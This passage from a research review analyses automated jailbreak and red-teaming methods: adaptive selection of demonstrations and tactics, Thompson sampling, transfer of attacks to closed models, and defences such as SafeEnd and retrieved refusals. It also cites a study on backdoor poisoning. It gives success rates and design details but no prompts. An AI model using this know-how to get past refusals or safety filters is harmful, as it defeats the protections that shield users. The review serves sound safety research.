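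None of these rules has fitted parameters, so they aren't trained selectors in the sense of the retrievers for ordinary tasks. The baseline was an older method that uses feedback only once. It generates 1,000 prompts, picks examples from among them with a preference for high scores, and generates 1,000 more. These are the shares of attempts that the classifiers judged unsafe, with the share of unique prompts in brackets:

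| Rule | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion, medium safety setting | GPT-Neo (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback used once | 34% (98%) | 24% (99%) | 10% (100%) |
| Queue | 54% (40%) | 55% (67%) | 39% (94%) |
| Stack | 63% (94%) | 50% (97%) | 46% (94%) |
| Scoring | 85% (57%) | 91% (31%) | 51% (85%) |
| Scoring with stack | 70% (97%) | 56% (95%) | 52% (95%) |

Scoring has the highest success rate on both image generators, partly because the attacker model tends to repeat an effective prompt once it has one among its examples. If successful prompts repeat as often as the others, scoring finds about 49 distinct successes per 100 attempts on plain Stable Diffusion, and scoring with the stack finds about 68. On the medium safety setting, the figures are 28 and 54. Successful prompts probably repeat more often than the others, which would widen the gap.

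A tester who wants to find every way a model can fail would prefer the rule with the lower success rate. Mehrabi and colleagues also tried a bonus for examples that differ from one another. A larger bonus produced more varied prompts but fewer successes.

Scoring can work even when some of the feedback is wrong. When Mehrabi and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the classifiers' verdicts, it still succeeded 89% of the time on Stable Diffusion, and with 20% flipped, it succeeded 78% of the time. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a judge that is consistently wrong about one kind of response would keep steering the examples towards it.

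Of these experiments, only the text one targeted a language model. Its target, GPT-Neo, is a poor stand-in for a modern assistant because it is a plain text predictor with no refusal training. The classifier also looked for toxic language, not answers to harmful requests. The experiment shows that feedback helps provoke toxic text, which is easier than getting past a refusal.

### Thompson sampling over past attempts

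FLIRT's list holds only four examples, so it can permanently lose a useful one. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a growing database of successful and nearly successful attempts. Each entry pairs a blocked image prompt with a rewritten version. For a new blocked prompt, the method picks three entries as examples and has an attacker model rewrite the prompt in the same way.

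If the three examples were always the ones with the best record, newer examples that might be better would never be tried. This is known as a bandit problem, and Chin and colleagues use a standard solution called Thompson sampling, which picks each example about as often as it is likely to be the best one.

Each example has two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. Success adds to α and failure adds to β. At every step, the method draws a number between 0 and 1 for each example from the distribution Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β). It then puts the three examples with the highest draws into the prompt.

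Suppose example A has succeeded three times and failed once, so its distribution is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67. Example B is new, so its draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. B's draw will beat A's a third of the time, which is often enough to find out whether B works. If B then fails three times, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 4), and its draw will beat A's only about 4% of the time.

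A near miss also adds a fraction to each number, and an image that strays too far from the original request counts against the examples. All three examples receive the same update, so a useless one can build up a good record by appearing with strong ones. The method also keeps a single record per example, which assumes that an example is equally useful for every request.

Chin and colleagues tested this on 466 nudity prompts that all six of their target models had blocked. The targets were versions of Stable Diffusion with different safety mechanisms. The table compares three ways of picking examples from the database. "Mostly best" is a rule known as ε-greedy, which normally takes the examples with the best records and occasionally takes random ones. The figures are the share of prompts for which the method got past the safety mechanism and kept the original intent:

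| Safety mechanism | Mostly best | Random | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44.4% | 43.4% | 48.7% |
| SLD-MAX | 51.3% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Receler | 29.8% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 12.5% | 15.9% | 17.6% |
| SAFREE | 28.3% | 34.8% | 39.9% |
| RECE | 20.6% | 25.8% | 29.6% |

Thompson sampling beat random choice by about two to six percentage points. Both methods' figures are averages of three runs that typically varied by one to three points, so the lead on AdvUnlearn could be noise, but the lead across all six probably isn't. Relying on the best records did worse than random choice on five of the six, apparently because it commits too early.

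Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Each version stores its own attempts, so a better selection method also builds a better database to choose from.

Having a database at all seems to matter more, but it's hard to tell how much more. With three fixed, handwritten examples, the success rate was only 4% to 35%. Those figures appear to come from a single pass through the prompts, while the table's figures come from 2,000 iterations, or about four per prompt. When Chin and colleagues gave both approaches one pass, replaying past attempts added two to nine points.

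Replay also made the attacks more varied. Chin and colleagues had a language model label the strategy behind each successful rewrite, then calculated an effective number of strategies, which gives little weight to rare ones. This number was 5.4 with replay, 1.6 with fixed examples and 2.4 for FLIRT. But all these targets are image generators, whose safety mechanisms work quite differently from a chatbot's learned refusals.

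### A network that learns from a judge

The closest published case to a trained selector of jailbreak material is *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), by Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One. They train a small network to choose what goes into an attacker model's instructions, but it doesn't choose demonstrations. Each instruction combines a harmful request with one or more tactics, which are short descriptions of a technique, such as presenting a request as fiction.

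The team used 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from WildJailbreak, a public collection. These form about 672 million possible pairs of one request and one tactic. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picks combinations at random, so its attacks are varied, but it doesn't learn from the ones that succeed.

The network can't score all 672 million combinations before every attack, so each trial starts with 500 random ones. A sentence encoder turns each request and each tactic into 768 numbers, which a second step compresses to ten. The network takes the ten numbers for the request and the ten for the tactic, passes them through one hidden layer of 100 units and predicts the chance of success. It has 2,201 weights, compared with billions in the language models it works with.

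The selected combination goes to the attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, which writes an attack. The target responds, and a judge model, Llama Guard 2, returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. The network then adjusts its weights θ to reduce

loss = ½ · Σ [f(xᵢ) − rᵢ]² + (λ/2t) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where f(xᵢ) is its prediction for trial i, rᵢ is the verdict, t is the number of trials so far and θ₀ is the set of starting weights. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second part keeps the weights near their starting values early on, when there is little evidence, and fades as trials accumulate.

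After a success, the system blocks that exact combination, so the network can't score points by repeating a known attack and has to find others like it. The sentence encoder helps with this because one success raises the predictions for similar requests. When Zymet and colleagues replaced this encoder with the original BERT, whose vectors reflect meaning less well, the network learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

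#### Thompson sampling with a network

Chin and colleagues could keep a separate record for each example, but nearly all the combinations here will never get a single trial. Neural Thompson sampling estimates the uncertainty from the network itself. For each candidate x, it draws a score from a normal distribution with

mean = f(x) and variance = λ · g(x)ᵀ U⁻¹ g(x),

and picks the candidate with the highest draw. The gradient g(x) records how much each weight affects the prediction for x. The matrix U starts at λ times the identity matrix and grows with every trial by the product g(x)·g(x)ᵀ for the selected candidate. If earlier trials depended on the same weights as x, the variance is small. If x depends on weights that earlier trials barely used, the variance stays large and x has a better chance of a lucky draw.

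The constant λ controls how fast the uncertainty shrinks. For a network with one weight and a gradient that always equals 1, the variance after n trials is λ/(λ + n). The variance starts at 1 for any λ, but after 99 trials the standard deviation is 0.1 if λ is 1 and 0.01 if λ is 0.01. If two candidates then have predicted success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the weaker one wins about 24% of the draws with λ = 1 and practically none with λ = 0.01.

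Zymet and colleagues call the version with λ = 1 subtle, because it keeps exploring. Their aggressive version uses λ = 0.1 against Mistral-7B and λ = 0.01 against two Llama models, and mostly exploits what it has learned.

Thompson sampling doesn't seem essential to the result. In tests on Mistral-7B, a network using Thompson sampling with λ = 0.01 ended with a success rate of about 78%, compared with about 75% for a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of drawing random scores. Adding a second hidden layer or doubling the number of candidates per trial made no measurable difference.

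### Better tactics or easier requests?

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each target, both with the network and with random combination. The percentages are the share of trials that the judge counted as successful, and the numbers in brackets are the distinct requests among the successes:

| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
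| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

The aggressive version more than doubled the success rate on Mistral, tripled it on Llama-3.3 and raised it fivefold on Llama-3. These are large effects for such a small network that learned only from yes-or-no verdicts. Part of the advantage carried over to a target the network had not trained on.

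But the network chooses the request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate either by finding better tactics or by choosing requests the target is more likely to answer. Judging by the numbers in brackets, it seems to have done plenty of the second. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version had 4,500 successes with only 1,052 different requests, so the target answered each of those requests more than four times on average. Random combination had 876 successes with 864 different requests. The aggressive version's success rate was five times as high, but the target answered only 22% more requests.

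The design makes such repetition easy. With 500 candidates per trial, a given request comes up about 99 times in a run, usually with a different tactic. Blocking successful combinations doesn't stop the network from choosing the same request again.

Other measurements support this. The aggressive version's successful requests had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with about 0.16 for random combination (1 would mean identical). On Mistral-7B, they grew steadily more alike during the run. Its tactics stayed varied, with around 480 different ones in every 500 successes on that model. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets have protections against particular kinds of request, but not necessarily against particular kinds of tactic. If so, the network had more to gain from choosing the request than from choosing the tactic.

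Some of the requests it found are also fairly mild. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version concentrated on medical and health topics. In the subtle version, the largest group of successful requests (24%) concerned mental health, and the example given for that group is a request for ways to suppress anxiety without seeing a doctor. A developer may well want to know that a model answers this badly, but the success rate gives such an answer the same weight as instructions for a weapon, which are far more serious.

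The subtle version is better evidence for the method. It found 25% to 53% more distinct requests than random combination, and its successful requests were about as varied, which addresses the criticism about repetition. An experiment with three tactics per instruction instead of one also addressed this criticism. An aggressive network found successful attacks for 3,663 requests on Mistral-7B and 2,725 on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 2,387 and 1,709 for random combination. Its success rates of 54% and 37% were lower than with one tactic, but more requests succeeded.

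Measuring the choice of tactics alone requires giving both methods the same requests. Zymet and colleagues fixed the requests in one test of 400 HarmBench behaviours. The trained network could choose only the tactic, and it had up to 150 attempts per behaviour. It elicited all 400 behaviours from Mistral-7B and 93% of them from Llama-3-70B. AutoDAN-Turbo, the best earlier method in the comparison, elicited 98% and 67%, respectively.

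The test allows 150 attempts per behaviour but has no baseline with random tactics. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, attacks would succeed on 95% of the behaviours within that limit. Random combination succeeded in 8.8% of trials on Llama-3-70B, although with different requests and a different judge. Some HarmBench behaviours are surely much harder than average, so random tactics might not reach 93%, but they could come close. The test shows that the whole system is effective, but not how much the trained network contributes when it can't pick the request.

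A selector that picks demonstrations for the target's own prompt would have this problem only if it could also choose the final request. The searches by Zheng and colleagues and by Hua and Wei keep the request fixed and change only the context, so their comparisons with random choice are cleaner than the 10,000-trial runs, even though their random baselines have weaknesses.

### The value of a set

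Chin and colleagues score each example separately, and so does FLIRT when it optimises for success alone. This works only if a set's value is roughly the sum of its members' values. The clearest evidence against that assumption comes from training data. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns from planted training examples and shows only when a trigger appears. The study kept the model, the trigger and the number of planted examples fixed and changed only which examples were planted. Across three setups with LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

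They write the value of a set as

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …,

where aᵢ is what example i contributes alone and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having both i and j. If b is negative, the two examples are redundant. If it's positive, they are complementary and achieve more together than separately. Pushing hard for the highest individual scores could even lower the success rate.

For example, suppose demonstrations A and B each add 5 percentage points alone but 30 together, while C and D each add 15 alone but only 18 together. A selector that ranks demonstrations individually would choose C and D and miss the better pair. Penalising overlap would lower the score for C and D together, but the selector would still miss A and B because each adds little alone.

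The formula that Zhang and colleagues propose for harmful demonstrations allows for redundancy but not complementarity, so a demonstration that looks weak alone can't become strong when combined with others. It is an open question whether real demonstrations behave this way. The result for backdoors may not hold for prompts, because planted training examples change a model's weights and demonstrations don't.

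Zymet and colleagues' network could in principle learn such interactions because it reads the request and all the tactics together. They give this as a reason for the design, but none of their experiments compares the network with one that scores each part separately.

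## Do selected demonstrations work on other models?

An attacker who can't see a closed model's output probabilities could select demonstrations on an open model and try them on the closed one. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing selected demonstrations with random ones on the new model. Evidence from related attacks suggests that part of the gain from selection would carry over. The loss would probably be largest between dissimilar models, or from an easy target to a hard one.

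Papers use "transfer" to mean three things: reusing the same demonstrations on a new target model, using an already trained selector to pick new demonstrations for that model, or running the whole selection method again on it. Reusing demonstrations may take only one prompt, while running the method again requires the same access and number of queries as the first time.

Success on a new model doesn't prove transfer, because that model might have responded unsafely without the attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) illustrates transfer with a jailbreak prompt for Llama-3-70B that also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m. But OPT-125m has no refusal training, so it might well have responded unsafely to a plain request too.

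A fairer measure is the share of the gain that survives the move,

retained share = (reused − random) / (rerun − random),

where all three are success rates on the new target. If random demonstrations succeed 20% of the time, reused ones 35% and freshly selected ones 50%, the retained share is one half.

### Running the selection again

Nearly all published results on selected demonstrations come from running the method again for each target. The searches by Zheng and colleagues and by Hua and Wei both score contexts on the model under attack. Ma and colleagues optimise their topic mix separately for each target model, so their results show that the method works on several models but not whether a mix tuned on one would help on another. They could have tested this by trying their Llama-3.1-8B mixes on their other four models.

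Random demonstrations clearly can work on many models. Wei and colleagues broke both Vicuna and GPT-4 with them. But *GUARD* (2025), which tests how well jailbreak prompts transfer between models, leaves out their attack because its prompts are the same for every model. Since the attack was never adapted to a source model, it has no source-specific advantage to lose on another one. Its results provide the "random" term in the formula but not the other two.

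Selected demonstrations may be less effective on other models, since harmless demonstrations weaken the attack on Gemma and Llama but make no clear difference on OLMo.

### Demonstrations written by another model

Hua and Wei tested whether it matters which model wrote the demonstrations. They normally had each target write its own pool, but they also tried pools from other models. They ran the greedy search again on each target, so this tests whether a pool transfers, not whether a selection does. These are the shares of responses judged harmful with eight demonstrations:

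| Target | Own pool, random | Own pool, greedy | Llama-2's pool, random | Llama-2's pool, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 16.9% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1% | 51.9% | 30.1% | 35.4% |
| Starling-LM-7B | 52.4% | 72.0% | 48.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5% | 83.5% | 41.3% | 73.5% |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 87.4% | 92.3% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

With greedy selection, the target's own demonstrations worked better than Llama-2's on four of the five models, by 6 to 16.5 percentage points. Llama-2's worked better on Starling-LM. How the demonstrations were selected generally mattered more than which model wrote them. On every model except OpenChat, demonstrations selected from Llama-2's pool beat random ones from the target's own pool. The own-pool greedy figures for Starling-LM and Qwen2.5 are averages over four runs. The other figures come from single runs, though over four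 runs Llama-3.1 averaged 55.7% and OpenChat 91.8%.

The advantage of the target's own pool was also smaller in shorter prompts. Llama-3.1 gave harmful responses 38.9% of the time with two greedily chosen demonstrations from its own pool and 39.9% of the time with two from Llama-2's. When Llama-2 was the target, two demonstrations from Qwen2.5's pool produced harmful responses more often than two from Llama-2's own (13.8% compared with 9.9%), but eight from Qwen2.5's pool did so less often than eight from Llama-2's own (7.4% compared with 13.8%).

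Hua and Wei's explanation is that a model more readily imitates text to which it assigns a high probability. Llama-2's average perplexity was 3.2 on the responses in its own demonstrations, 4.7 on those in Starling-LM's and 8.5 on those in Qwen2.5's. To test the idea, they removed the demonstrations with the highest perplexity under Llama-2 from Starling-LM's pool, then attacked Llama-2 with eight of the rest. The share of requests with at least one harmful response in 16 tries rose from 46% to 60%, almost matching the 62% for Llama-2's own pool. A stricter filter reduced the share to 50%, which they attribute to less variety among the demonstrations.

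With only 50 requests, the rise from 46% to 60% is a difference of seven requests. The explanation also fails when Starling-LM is the target. Its average perplexity was 5.1 on Llama-2's responses and 2.1 on its own, yet Llama-2's responses worked better with eight demonstrations.

If familiarity does matter, a set that suits one model's style could lose some of its effect on another. An attacker might avoid this by choosing demonstrations that are familiar to several models, but Hua and Wei didn't test that.

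### Moving a trained selector

The only direct test of a trained selector on a new target comes from Zymet and colleagues, whose network chooses requests and tactics for an attacker model, not demonstrations. They trained it for 10,000 trials against Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then used it against the other model for 5,000 trials without retraining:

| Trained on → used on | Version | Random combination | Transferred network | Network trained on the new target | Retained share |
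|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 → Mistral | Subtle | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 54% |
| Llama-3 → Mistral | Aggressive | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 96% |
| Mistral → Llama-3 | Subtle | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% | 143% |
| Mistral → Llama-3 | Aggressive | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% | 46% |

The transferred network beat random combination in all four cases. Zymet and colleagues report higher retention in three of them (86%, 98% and 56%) because they divide one success rate by the other without first subtracting the success rate of random combination. By their measure, a network that did no better than random combination would have 69% retention on Mistral in the subtle case.

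Even the shares in the table are probably too high. The average for the network trained on the new target includes early trials, when it had learned very little, whereas the transferred network had finished training before its first trial. This could explain why the subtle version appeared to retain more than 100%. In a separate test, an aggressive network with the same setting as the one trained on Llama-3 reached about 78% on Mistral by the end of training, compared with 55.5% for the transferred network.

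It is also unclear what the network carried over from one model to the other, because some requests probably succeed easily on both. Zymet and colleagues don't report how many distinct requests succeeded after transfer. When the aggressive network moved from Mistral to Llama-3, its successful requests were slightly more alike than those of a network trained on Llama-3 (average similarity 0.27 compared with 0.24), so its successes may have come from a fairly narrow set of requests.

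Zymet and colleagues suggest training on an easy target to find weaknesses in a hard one, because the improvement over random combination was proportionally larger on Llama-3. The aggressive network, for example, multiplied the success rate by 2.9 on Llama-3 and by 2.2 on Mistral. But the baseline on Llama-3 was only 8.8%, so even a small gain there produces a large multiple. The success rate rose by 17 percentage points on Llama-3 and by 30 on Mistral.

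### Attackers that overfit one target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, give a fuller picture of how training on one target affects others. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to hold conversations of up to five turns that lead a target towards a harmful answer. These are conversations, not selected demonstrations, and the attacker reads each reply before it writes the next message. The table shows success rates with one attempt per request, averaged over three benchmarks:

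| Attacker trained on | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 43% | 23% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 78% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 57% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 87% | 84% |

The attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded less than half as often on Llama and GPT-OSS as it did on Qwen. It still did about twice as well on them as the untrained attacker, so some of what it learned was general. By the same measure as before, it retained 33% of the gain from training directly on Llama and 37% of the gain from training directly on GPT-OSS. The attackers trained on Llama and GPT-OSS both retained more than 90% of the gain from training directly on Qwen.

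The aggressive version of Zymet and colleagues' network shows the same asymmetry, as does *CCJA* (2025), which tests jailbreak prompts without selected demonstrations. In *CCJA*, prompts for better-protected models tended to keep working on weaker ones, but prompts for weaker models typically lost about 20% of their success on better-protected ones. Demonstrations selected on a poorly protected open model will therefore probably be substantially less successful on a well-protected closed one.

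He et al. conclude that training on a better-protected model teaches a more general attack. The attacker trained on Qwen averaged 42% success on its two unseen targets, while those trained on Llama and GPT-OSS each averaged around 70%. Much of that difference exists because the two higher averages include Qwen, the easiest target. The conclusion still holds when comparing attackers on the same target, but the effect is smaller. The attacker trained on Qwen trailed the one trained on GPT-OSS by 16 percentage points on Llama, and the one trained on Llama by 8 points on GPT-OSS.

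Training on two targets seems to help much more. The attacker trained this way reached a 90% success rate on Qwen, which was not one of its training targets. It also succeeded on 75% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older closed models.

Part of this advantage may come from dropping a refusal penalty. When training against a single target, He and colleagues usually penalised the attacker whenever the target refused a message, but they did not do this in mixed training. In a separate comparison, the penalty raised the success rate of an attacker trained on Qwen from 88.5% to 92.1% on Qwen itself, but lowered it from 66.2% to 41.4% on a GPT-OSS model. For an attacker trained on Gemma 3 27B, the penalty lowered success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70% to 31%.

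A selector that learns from a target's refusals could have the same problem, because the more closely it fits one model's refusals, the less its choices may help on another. An obvious remedy is to train it on feedback from several models, but nobody seems to have tried this with harmful demonstrations.

Transfer was better within a model family. On HarmBench, the attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 64% of the time against Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 43% against GPT-OSS-20B and 45% against Llama-3.1-8B.

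### Similar models share weaknesses

A likely reason is that related models represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counts as successful if its highest score is at least 0.5.

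To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the hidden states. For each prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbours, which are the other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs of neighbouring prompts they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, refusals shouldn't affect the result.

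They then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails on the second, when both are picked at random. A value of 0.5 means that strength predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

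Prediction improved as the similarity between models rose. Angell and colleagues show this relationship in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so similarity isn't necessary for transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and some of those pairs are models from the same family.

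A high AUROC means that strong attacks are more likely to transfer than weak ones, even if most attacks don't transfer. This suggests that a set of demonstrations that works nearly every time on the source model is a better candidate for transfer than one that works occasionally.

The team also tried to show that similarity causes transfer. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which made their representations more alike (in one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42). In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence than a correlation, but imitation may also change the model in ways this measure of similarity doesn't capture.

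Only one of the 33 techniques in the sample, "Few-Shot JSON", resembles the attacks that selectors build. It presents an example request with its response as part of a dataset. None of the techniques selects demonstrations or uses a many-shot prompt, so applying the findings to selected demonstrations is an extrapolation.

A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. It attributes this to personas being written in natural language, which different models represent in similar ways, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. Plain demonstrations are also natural language, so they may transfer fairly well. Zheng et al. and Hua and Wei add model-specific formatting, which probably transfers less well.

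Optimising an attack on one model can also make it depend on that model. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, found that optimised adversarial text overfits the source model's parameters, which limits its success on other models. A search over demonstrations has less freedom to overfit because it chooses among readable examples instead of inventing arbitrary strings. But it still compares hundreds of contexts using one model's probabilities, so some of the contexts it selects will score well because of that model's peculiarities.

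## Which defences work against selected demonstrations?

Several defences greatly reduce the success of harmful demonstrations, but nearly all the evidence comes from random demonstrations and from attackers who didn't know about the defence. A defence changes the prompt or the model, so demonstrations selected without it may lose some of their advantage, much as they might on a new target. A stricter test would repeat the selection with the defence in place, but the original evaluations of the four main prompt defences didn't do this. However, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* notes that Zheng and colleagues' attack had high success rates even against defended models.

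### Refusals at the start of the prompt

The In-Context Defense, which Wei and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, uses demonstrations to encourage refusal. A developer pairs a few harmful requests with a model's refusals and puts these pairs before the user's prompt. The team used one or two pairs, with random requests from AdvBench and refusals from Vicuna.

According to their theory, k refusals bring the model within ε of the safe generator's level of risk once

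k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1−λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

This is the attack's formula with λ, the weight on the harmful generator, replaced by 1−λ, the weight on the safe one. Safety training has brought 1−λ close to 1, so its logarithm is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the number of refusals needed. With the same invented values (λ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1), three refusals are enough, whereas the attack needed ten demonstrations.

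But the formula assumes a prompt with no harmful demonstrations in it. If a prompt contains both kinds and each shifts the odds by about the same factor, a refusal cancels only one harmful demonstration. Two refusals should then do little against a long attack. These are Wei and colleagues' success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Harmful demonstrations | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
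| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

The harmful demonstrations were random, and the attacker didn't adapt them to the defence. Wei and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the refusals, but that attacker used Zou and colleagues' token-level attack instead of demonstrations. Across three open models, two refusals lowered the attack's average success rate from 65% to 40%. On Vicuna, the rate fell from 95% to 75%. The defence looks much stronger when the attack is prepared on other models without the refusals, since the rate then fell from 60% to 4%.

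The refusals had little effect on speed or benchmark scores. Two of them added 2% to Vicuna's response time and less than 1% to GPT-4's. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna's average score went from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, barely changed for Vicuna and rose slightly for GPT-4. These benchmarks don't measure whether the model starts refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

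Other teams have since tested the defence on longer attacks and other models. One of these tests is in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the original paper.

| Tested by | Target | Harmful demonstrations | No defence | In-Context Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 10 | 87% | 56% |
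| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B (text attacks) | 8 | 53% | 41% |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Average of three open models | 50 | 45% | 20% |
| Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | 205 | 61% | 54% |

The defence was weakest against the longest prompt, where refusals at the start are furthest from the final request. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the defence did best against 50 demonstrations. The models, judges and refusals also differed between the tests.

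### A refusal after the final request

Wei and colleagues mention that a developer could instead put the refusals after the user's conversation. SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues built on their theory of small training steps, does this by adding a short harmful request and a two-sentence refusal after the user's final request. This pair is the same for every model and attack, and adding it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

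Their comparison is especially useful because it includes PANDAS, the attack by Ma and colleagues that optimises the mix of topics. It also covers several alternatives:

- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable.
- Goal prioritisation generates five answers and ranks them.
- MTSA and MUSE retrain the model on conversations that lead towards harm.

These are the success rates on HarmBench for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the time each defence adds to a 64-shot request:

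| Defence | Plain demonstrations | PANDAS | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.9 s |
| In-Context Defense, ten refusals | 55.0% | 58.5% | 0.3 s |
| Goal prioritisation | 52.0% | 55.0% | 7.5 s |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 30.5% | – |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 27.0% | – |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.05 s |

Chen and colleagues label these as 32-shot results, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as the undefended rate with 64 demonstrations.

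PANDAS had only a small advantage over plain demonstrations on HarmBench, but on AdvBench it succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, compared with 74.8% for plain demonstrations. SafeEnd lowered these rates to 4.9% and 4.5%, so it also worked against the more effective prompts. PANDAS changes the wording of demonstrations as well as their topics, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The attacker also didn't know about the defence, and Chen and colleagues leave more adaptive attackers to future work.

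Longer prompts didn't weaken SafeEnd. With 32 to 256 demonstrations, the attack success rate stayed at or below 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the undefended attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time, and SafeEnd roughly halved that. SafeEnd also cut the success rates of two other attacks, which steer a conversation towards harm over several messages, to 0% on all four models in the main comparison. Without SafeEnd, one of these attacks had succeeded on every AdvBench request against GPT-4o.

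It is less clear why the defence works. Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal shifts the model's representation of the request back towards the harmful region. But these models process text from left to right, so a refusal that comes after the request can affect only later hidden states, not those already computed for the request. A simpler explanation is that the model begins its answer just after processing a refusal.

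A refusal in that position had little effect on general performance or on how often the models refused harmless requests. Llama's average score on seven general and long-context benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The largest change in refusals was on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, where Qwen's rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

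### Refusals matched to the request

The In-Context Defense and SafeEnd use the same refusals for every prompt. Safety Context Retrieval, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, chooses refusals separately for each prompt, so the defender also selects demonstrations. Its pool starts with 50,000 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. An embedding model finds the pairs (usually four) whose requests are most similar to the incoming prompt, and the system adds them to the context.

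When developers discover a new kind of attack, they can add examples of it, paired with refusals, to the pool instead of retraining the model. For two of the three attacks tested, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the system to retrieve examples of the right attack nearly every time, even from the full pool.

The test with harmful demonstrations used 50-shot prompts. It compared retrieval with the In-Context Defense and with a self-reminder, a written instruction to respond safely:

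| Target | No defence | Self-reminder | In-Context Defense | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5% | 9.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 26.5% | 23.8% | 14.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 7.8% |
| Average | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |

The harmful demonstrations didn't come from a search against these models, and the attacker didn't know about the defence. The pool that protects against common attacks contains plain requests, so any matching was probably by subject, not by the form of the attack.

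Matching may not explain the whole improvement either. The system wraps the retrieved refusals in instructions to answer safely, and the self-reminder column suggests such instructions can help a great deal on their own. Testing the same instructions with random refusals from the pool would isolate the benefit of retrieval.

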